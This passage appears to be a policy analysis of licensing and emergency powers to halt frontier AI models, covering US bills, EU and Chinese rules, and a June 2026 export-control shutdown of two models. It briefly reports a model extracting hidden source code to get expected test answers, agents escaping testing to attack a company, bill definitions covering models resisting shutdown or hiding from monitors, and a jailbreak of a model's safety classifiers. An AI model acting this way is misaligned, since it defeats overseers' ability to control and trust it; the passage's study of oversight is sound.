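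Appeals matter because so many refusals are wrong. Suppose a second panel, with new evidence, overturns 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones. It allows the release of about 6.9 safe models, which saves $34 billion, and an additional 0.16 dangerous ones. With these figures, the appeal is worthwhile unless a dangerous model would do more than about $214 billion of damage. For the very worst dangers, an appeal panel would have to overturn a much smaller share of correct refusals. A panel that only reread the first examiners' file would also achieve little, because it would tend to repeat their mistakes.

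The example leaves out deterrence. Some developers would fix or abandon a dangerous model before applying, and counting refusals would miss that benefit. The example also treats a refusal as final. A developer would usually correct the problem and apply again, as companies do in China, so the $5 billion is better read as the cost of a long delay.

### Caution, capture and expertise

Real examiners might do worse than the ones in the example. Economists have long accused the FDA of excessive caution, because a harmful drug that it approved is widely reported, while few people can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would have the same incentive, and the 10% error rate could easily become 30%. In 1992, Congress addressed part of this problem by letting the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for deadlines. The agency now aims to decide on most standard applications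 for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. Ten months is a long time in AI, so a workable licence would need a much shorter deadline and an exemption for minor changes.

Licensing can also protect companies that already have licences from competition. If an application costs $30 million, that is 0.06% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 30% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Stanford HAI warns that this could concentrate the market and hinder useful safety research. The suspicion that licensing favours established companies has some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements.

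By 2026, large companies were not obviously seeking a licensing agency. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who run two of the largest AI developers, spoke to Trump shortly before he withdrew the voluntary order, according to Görgen, but this doesn't prove they changed his mind. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A company that expected to control its regulator would have less reason to want a judge to make that decision.

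Companies that oppose an agency may still capture it once it exists, because officials may come to depend on the industry for information and later for jobs. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can join regulated companies, staff rotation, and subsidies for smaller applicants. The Center for AI Policy's first draft would have barred senior officials from owning AI shares and excluded anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from those posts, which thezvi thought might be too harsh. An agency that excluded everyone with recent experience at a frontier laboratory would probably struggle to understand how frontier models work.

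Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, expects public agencies to struggle to hire such people. The model bill tried to address this by allowing pay of up to 150% of the normal rate. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, to an imitation of the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while the banks paid them. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a strong testing team, but its results don't decide whether a company may sell its product. A team with that power would need many more lawyers and much better records. For now, the third premise is plausible for a small number of models that could cause mass casualties, but weak for anything broader.

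### Models beyond the law's reach

Koonin disputes the fourth premise in a paper for the Hoover Institution. He argues that no single country can control what capabilities exist, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions do advanced AI research and publish what they learn, and anyone can buy computing power. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that regulating development is equally practical.

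Far fewer organisations can train the most capable models than do research. Training these models takes enormous quantities of chips, usually in data centres that are hard to hide. A government can also make foreign companies apply for a licence to sell to its residents, as China does. This gives the government of a large market, such as the United States, considerable power over any developer that wants paying customers.

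Licensing gives a government little control over a foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights, because people in the licensing country can download them within hours. Domestic open-weight developers are easier to reach but difficult to license, because the usual conditions require a developer to trace users, monitor what they do and switch the model off, which it can't do once the weights are public. Enforcing those conditions strictly would ban powerful open-weight models, while exempting those models would leave a gap in the system. Cantwell's outline proposes specialised standards for open models but doesn't settle whether a model could fail them.

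A licence requirement that foreign developers can evade may still give defenders time to prepare. If an American agency refuses a model that is unusually good at hacking, and a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent eight months later, software companies have had eight months to repair the flaws that such a model would find. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better detection take longer to develop. But during those eight months American companies might lose customers and researchers to competitors whose models no American official has examined, which was Trump's stated worry about the May order.

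Even inside the country, a deployment licence wouldn't have prevented the summer's attacks, because they happened during testing. Of the earlier designs, only a development licence or a training permit would have applied in time, and examiners would have had to grant or refuse it with little evidence about the model itself.

### India's permission advisory

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or "unreliable", and to label its output as possibly wrong. The advisory followed a public row over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. After developers and investors protested, a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March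 the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required permission.

Opponents of licensing can fairly cite this as an example of how permission systems go wrong. The ministry acted after political embarrassment, and the wording could have covered every language model, since all are unreliable to some degree. The advisory set no test for a model to pass and no deadline for the ministry to answer. An official could have approved one company and ignored another without giving a reason. A government with a proper licensing law might also be tempted to use it against a model whose answers it disliked.

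Supporters of licensing can reply that the advisory had almost none of the features they ask for. It wasn't limited to catastrophic harm or to the most capable models, and it named no expert body to carry out examinations. Although it is therefore a poor test of whether a careful licence would work, it does show how a government may act when rushed, and a legislature drafting a licensing law in the weeks after an AI disaster would be rushed too. It is safest to define which models need permission, what developers must show and how long officials have to answer before anyone wants to refuse a particular model.

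## Suspension and revocation: grounds, proof and effect

A licence would be a weak safeguard if no one could revoke it, because examiners make mistakes and models change after approval. But most of the regimes described so far grant no permission that an authority could revoke. New York's office can't revoke a disclosure statement, and the EU doesn't require permission to release a model. A government without a licensing system has to order the developer to halt a model.

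### Six measures

People may call any of six measures a "ban". A refusal prevents an activity from starting. A lapse ends a permission on a set date without a decision. A suspension temporarily halts a permission or an activity. A revocation ends a permission permanently, so the holder must apply for a new one. A recall applies to copies that customers already have. An order to stop applies to the activity itself, so a government can issue one to a company that never needed permission.

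| Measure | Example | Who decides, and on what ground | Hearing | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The FDA rejects a new medicine | The FDA, because the company hasn't shown that the drug is safe and works | Available before the refusal is final | A better application |
| Lapse | A New York disclosure statement reaches its renewal date | Nobody | None | A new filing |
| Suspension | The US health secretary suspends a medicine's approval | The secretary, for an imminent hazard to public health | Soon afterwards | The secretary lifts it, or the FDA withdraws the approval |
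| Revocation | The FDA withdraws a medicine's approval | The FDA, because of new evidence or a false statement in the application | Available beforehand | A new application |
| Recall | The European Commission has a model recalled | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | Usually beforehand | Customers no longer have a working copy |
| Order to stop | The Commerce Secretary halts a model under the proposed FRONTIER Act | The Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent | Expiry, or rescission once the danger has passed |

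The burden of proof can also depend on whether the activity needed permission in the first place. If the FDA wants to withdraw a drug's approval and the company asks for a hearing, the company has to show that the drug is safe and effective (21 CFR 12.87). When a government orders a company to stop an activity that never needed permission, the government normally has to show that the activity is dangerous. Unclear test results could therefore be enough to revoke a licence but not to order a company to stop an activity that never required one.

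### Notice and a chance to comply

The ordinary US rule on suspending or revoking a federal licence is in 5 U.S.C. 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act. Before an agency starts proceedings, it must tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct may justify the action, and give the holder an opportunity to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The rule doesn't apply if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

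Suppose a federal licence required a developer's filter to block 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and inspectors found that it blocked 91%. Before starting proceedings, the agency would have to notify the developer in writing and give it a chance to repair the filter. The agency could start at once if the developer had knowingly weakened the filter. It could also do so if failing to block the extra 4% of requests put the public in serious danger, and it would probably argue this because the requests involved biological weapons.

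The section also protects a holder from losing a licence because the agency is slow to decide. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire until the agency has ruled on the application.

Medicines law has a separate emergency power. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(e), the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The company gets prompt notice and an expedited hearing. The secretary can't delegate the decision, which makes the power hard to use casually. In July 1977, Secretary Joseph Califano used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. The order took effect only after 90 days, so that patients could change to other treatments. The FDA withdrew the approval permanently the following year.

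Under FDA regulations, officials can declare an imminent hazard at any point in the chain of events that may lead to harm, without waiting for the final injury (21 CFR 2.5). This definition is useful for judging the AI bills, several of which also depend on the word "imminent".

### Withdrawal in the EU and China

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with certain duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These requests are effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't carry them out.

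The article sets no ground for a recall other than the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could recall a model without first evaluating it, although it needs an evaluation before it can request milder safeguards. A court would be unlikely to accept such a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission would have to explain why no milder measure would work, which would be hard without test results.

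The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act without hearing the provider first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider offers commitments that the Commission can make binding. Such commitments are the most likely outcome for a large developer that wants to keep selling in Europe. Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and doesn't specify what would end it.

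China's ground for cancelling a filing is much narrower. Under Article 33 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, whose filing procedure also applies to generative AI, the authorities cancel a filing that a company obtained by concealing facts or submitting false documents. In serious cases they can also order the company to stop updating its content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Losing the filing would matter far more to a large company than the fine, because it can't lawfully offer the service without a filing.

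The deception ground depends on whether the company was honest in the filing process, regardless of how dangerous its model is. A company that forged its training records could therefore lose its filing even if the model is harmless. For other breaches, the 2023 measures on generative AI let the authorities order corrections, then suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Chinese law generally gives companies a right to a hearing before the state revokes a permit, but it is unclear whether a filing counts as a permit.

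Neither power has been used against a frontier model in any well-known case. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 only since August 2026 and hasn't announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall. China's cyberspace regulator said in June 2025 that it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products in the first stage of its campaign against AI misuse. That figure covers many kinds of violation and doesn't show that any company lost its filing because of deception.

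### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed power to halt AI work of the American bills. Under section 8 of the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer had broken no rule. Violations without that risk could lead to fines but not to such an order.

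The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. These protections closely resemble those in section 558(c), but the bill has to provide them itself because an order to stop doesn't suspend a licence.

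Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to apply for a further, expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. If the developer applies on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April and the order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began. If the developer applies on 2 March, the decision is due by 1 April and the order lapses seven days after the decision, so by 8 April at the latest. In either case, the Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

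At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has published relevant methods. Section 8 doesn't require it to publish any, so a department that wanted to avoid technical argument would have a reason to publish none.

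No court could review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it. A company that earned $50 billion a year entirely from the suspended model would lose about $6.2 billion in revenue over 45 days. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order without materially different facts, which would prevent an endless series of unreviewed suspensions.

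A breach of an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), an independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to halt a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks by another route. An action taken outside Section 8 would be unenforceable if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. An official who gave a different reason, such as spying, might still be able to act outside Section 8. The restriction would not bind the states.

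#### The redraft

In September 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Since then, his co-sponsor Lori Trahan has been rewriting it and may proceed without him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, require companies to report more incidents, and add disclosures and audits for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. None of these changes concerns the halting power. In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, had asked for new language on keeping models contained, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will expire in early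 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A shutdown after an incident

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan announced theirs. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes it as a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". But the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) allows an order only after the Secretary has determined that a "covered incident" has occurred, so the Secretary could not act against a model just because it could cause a disaster.

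The bill defines incidents broadly. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others require no damage, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code to get the expected answer. If a model did something similar in a customer's software project, Homeland Security could arguably treat it as a loss of control. The Secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a national shutdown over a single case like this.

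The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore argue that the July attack on Hugging Face wasn't a covered incident, since it began in a test. The better reading is that it would be covered, because the bill limits red-teaming to controlled environments, and an agent that has broken out and is attacking another company is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "structured testing", so it should settle the point expressly.

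The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model would stay off in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill requires no hearing before the shutdown, specifies no standard of proof, and gives the order no expiry date. A company that defied an order could owe $20 million a day.

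### The Senate's draft and Anthropic's

A Senate draft might have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the talks among John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. The draft would also have required developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Blocking a model before release is closer to refusing a licence than to suspending one, even if developers don't have to apply for anything. A company could have challenged the block in federal court, but the senators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

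In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's decision before a model could be suspended. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, the Commerce Department could ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have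 72 hours to report such a risk to the department, and no other part of the federal government could suspend a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who halts the model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Timing of the danger | Present or impending | An incident has already occurred | Imminent |
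| Size of the harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | At least ten deaths or $100 million in damage; none for some incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| When a court first examines the evidence | After a final order | After the shutdown, if the company petitions | Before the suspension |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The amounts of harm they specify are nearly the same, but the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft or extortion by an unsupervised model. More importantly, it lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model keeps running until the department persuades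 a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but a department with weak evidence could fail to get one.

### How close a catastrophe must be

The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic calls its proposals sensible and says its draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company would benefit from a high threshold for using that power, having lost nearly three weeks of service from its best models in June. But a high threshold is desirable regardless of Anthropic's interests, because officials who can act on a vague suspicion can use the power against a company they dislike.

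Halting a model is also expensive. In the earlier example, a 45-day order cost the developer $6.2 billion in revenue, not counting any losses to its customers. If the only danger were $1 billion in property damage, the order would cost about six times as much as the damage, even if the damage were otherwise certain. Lost revenue overstates the real loss, because some customers would switch to an older model and the developer would save on computing. Still, the expense is a good argument for partial restrictions, which the FRONTIER Act allows. For example, the Secretary could bar a model from working on security software and leave the rest of the service alone.

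Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, raised the main objection to a threshold of this kind when it welcomed the FRONTIER Act. It wants the government to have tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A coalition of advocacy groups organised by ARI hasn't taken a position on the threshold, but the binding safety standards it wants would also let officials act on a breach without having to show that a disaster was near.

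The objection is strongest for biological weapons. Suppose somebody uses a model in January to learn how to make a pathogen, then needs six months to grow and release it. If "imminent" means that people are about to die, officials could act only in June, when suspending the model would no longer help because the person would already have the instructions. The FDA's definition avoids this problem by allowing officials to act at any point in the chain of events, and an AI law should copy it.

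The FRONTIER Act may already allow early action, perhaps by accident. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Together, these definitions require the risk to be present or impending, but not the harm itself. A model that could plausibly help with a weapon next year presents that risk today. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

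None of these thresholds specifies how probable the harm must be. A 0.1% chance of killing ten million people means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 90% chance of killing 60 people means 54. The first danger is far worse, even though the second looks much more like an emergency. A judge who required the harm to be likely would never act on the first danger.

### Served online, downloaded or kept inside

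A model that runs only on its developer's computers is the easiest to halt, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. The FRONTIER Act would also bind anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer evade it, such as a cloud company that keeps selling access for the developer. A shutdown can't undo what the model has already done, including advice users have saved and harmful software it has written.

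Customers may also depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a shutdown order raises concerns about business continuity. The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown would endanger critical infrastructure and whether customers could be moved to a backup or an earlier version. Moving them to an earlier version would probably be legal under the FRONTIER Act too, because an order automatically covers new versions made by modifying the named model, but covers the older version it was made from only if the Secretary names that one as well.

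Once a model's weights have been downloaded, an order mostly affects future copies. The EU defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as aiming to return or disable what customers already have, though these definitions strictly apply to AI systems, not models. The Commission could effectively withdraw an open-weight model from the developer's own website. A recall would mean asking thousands of unknown users to delete their copies, but Article 93 gives the Commission power only over providers.

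The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Its orders cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But they don't bind somebody who downloaded the weights before the order and has no connection with the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act could apply to a company that hosts an open model for customers, if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. In China, a company that runs another developer's open model for the public needs its own filing, so the authorities could act against each company separately, but they would still have no practical control over private copies.

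A model used only inside the company is the hardest to halt under most of these regimes. Article 93 refers to restricting a model's availability on the market, which is a poor fit for a model that isn't for sale, and China's filing system doesn't cover internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that sell access to a model, and it is unclear whether an order could extend to a second model that such a company keeps for internal use. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could have used it during the summer's attacks while the agents were still in testing. Anthropic's draft appears to allow a judge to do the same.

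Someone would also have to confirm that the company had obeyed. Outsiders can see when a public chatbot stops answering, but not when a model stops running in a private data centre. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to check compliance through audits, data from the system or inspections. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains no such requirement, though a very large developer's verifier might notice a breach.

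None of the three bills is reported to require a developer to destroy a suspended model, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires the developer to preserve the weights. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, and a developer that wins its case will want its model back. But someone could still steal a suspended model, so a suspension order would have to come with good security for as long as the weights exist.

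## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The bills before Congress would create a power to halt frontier models. In June 2026, without that power, the US government used export-control law to halt two of these models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the test is classified, a developer may not be able to tell beforehand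 whether its model will count, but it can ask.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although some summaries say they come before the public launch. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September and officials used the full period, the partners would get it on 1 October and the public later.

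The order sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. The test covers only hacking, so unusual skill at biology wouldn't cause a model to be covered.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Officials can't use section 3 as their authority for a licence, but section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

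### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

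The government knew about the launch, according to two news reports that each cite a source close to Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had notified the government several times and it hadn't objected. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

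On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it didn't explain.

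At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and that the requirement would last "until further notice".

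The letter didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside the government's, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

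Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

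Anthropic acknowledged in a later post that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

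If other models could do the same things, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new in the cases Amazon tested. Officials could still reasonably worry about what else it might unlock, because Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities behind its filters. Judging that risk would require evidence of how far the technique worked beyond Amazon's examples. Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This is some evidence that the risk was limited, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. The government hasn't published the evidence for Sacks's more alarming description.

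Officials gave other reasons for the order. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 12 June, said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could do little to meet that condition, even if it fixed a filter.

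### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

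Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

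Neither provision mentions AI models. The letter is lawful only if a model is something Commerce controls and letting somebody use it over the internet counts as exporting or transferring it.

Commerce's claim over a model is strongest for its weights, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A January 2025 rule put some weights under export control, but Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The export regulations define "technology" roughly as information required to develop, produce or use an item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't identify any controlled items for which Anthropic's models were required.

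Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer living in Ohio asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a web server, she receives a few paragraphs of text, and the model's weights stay on the computers that run it. Commerce can require a licence under this rule only if Anthropic has released technology to her.

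The case against Commerce rests largely on the department's own past positions. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguishes potential access to a technology from its release, because potential access doesn't reveal anything. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

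Commerce could respond that access to a model gradually gives away the technology behind it through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But one engineer with a web server can't distil a model, and the argument would apply equally to object code, which the rule leaves out.

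Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of the answers may themselves be controlled technology. If Fable 5 told the engineer how to build a tool for breaking into the server, the answer might be information necessary to develop a controlled item, and she would plainly have received it. This could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers. To justify requiring one for every conversation, Commerce would also have to show that Fable 5's filters couldn't keep dangerous answers out, which depends on the disputed jailbreak. Also, the letter controlled the models and didn't mention particular answers.

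For ordinary users, the existing rules therefore fit the narrow reading better. Commerce's position is much stronger on foreign employees who handle the weights, though barring those employees could have prevented some of the people best able to repair the filters from doing so.

The letter's worldwide reach is another difficulty, because section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter applied to a hospital in Canada as much as to an army in Russia. Four House members from both parties also asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order hadn't gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according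 to S&P Global (2026). Legion, an Anthropic customer, has made some of these arguments in a lawsuit.

### What officials tested

Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon. His bureau doesn't do such evaluations, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that assesses models.

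The government had therefore tested Fable 5 before the launch and, on Kessler's account, had its own assessment of the risk when it acted. But the standard it applied remains unclear. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. That standard tests what a model can do, whereas the complaint about the jailbreak concerned how well the filters worked, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.

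AInauten's *Weisses Haus blockt Claude Fable 5*, a short German news digest, reports that the White House also wanted Anthropic to close every jailbreak and that officials said the NSA had found ways to disable the guardrails. This evidence is thin, and the passages journalists have quoted from the Commerce letters contain no such demand.

If officials did apply that standard, Fable 5 was bound to fail it, and any other current model probably would too. Anthropic doubts that any developer can achieve perfect resistance today.

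Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed a more workable scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests of other models are right.

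### How the models came back

Commerce eased the restrictions with a letter on 26 June and ended them with another on 30 June:

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees |
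| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Some websites, including Corsummit (2026), reported that Fable 5 had returned before 1 July with identity checks. Documents from Commerce and Anthropic contradict this. Commerce's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic posted on 30 June that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide the next day, and confirmed the return in an update on 1 July. The confusion may have come from Anthropic's privacy policy. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that, while the controls were in force, the company amended the policy to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality.

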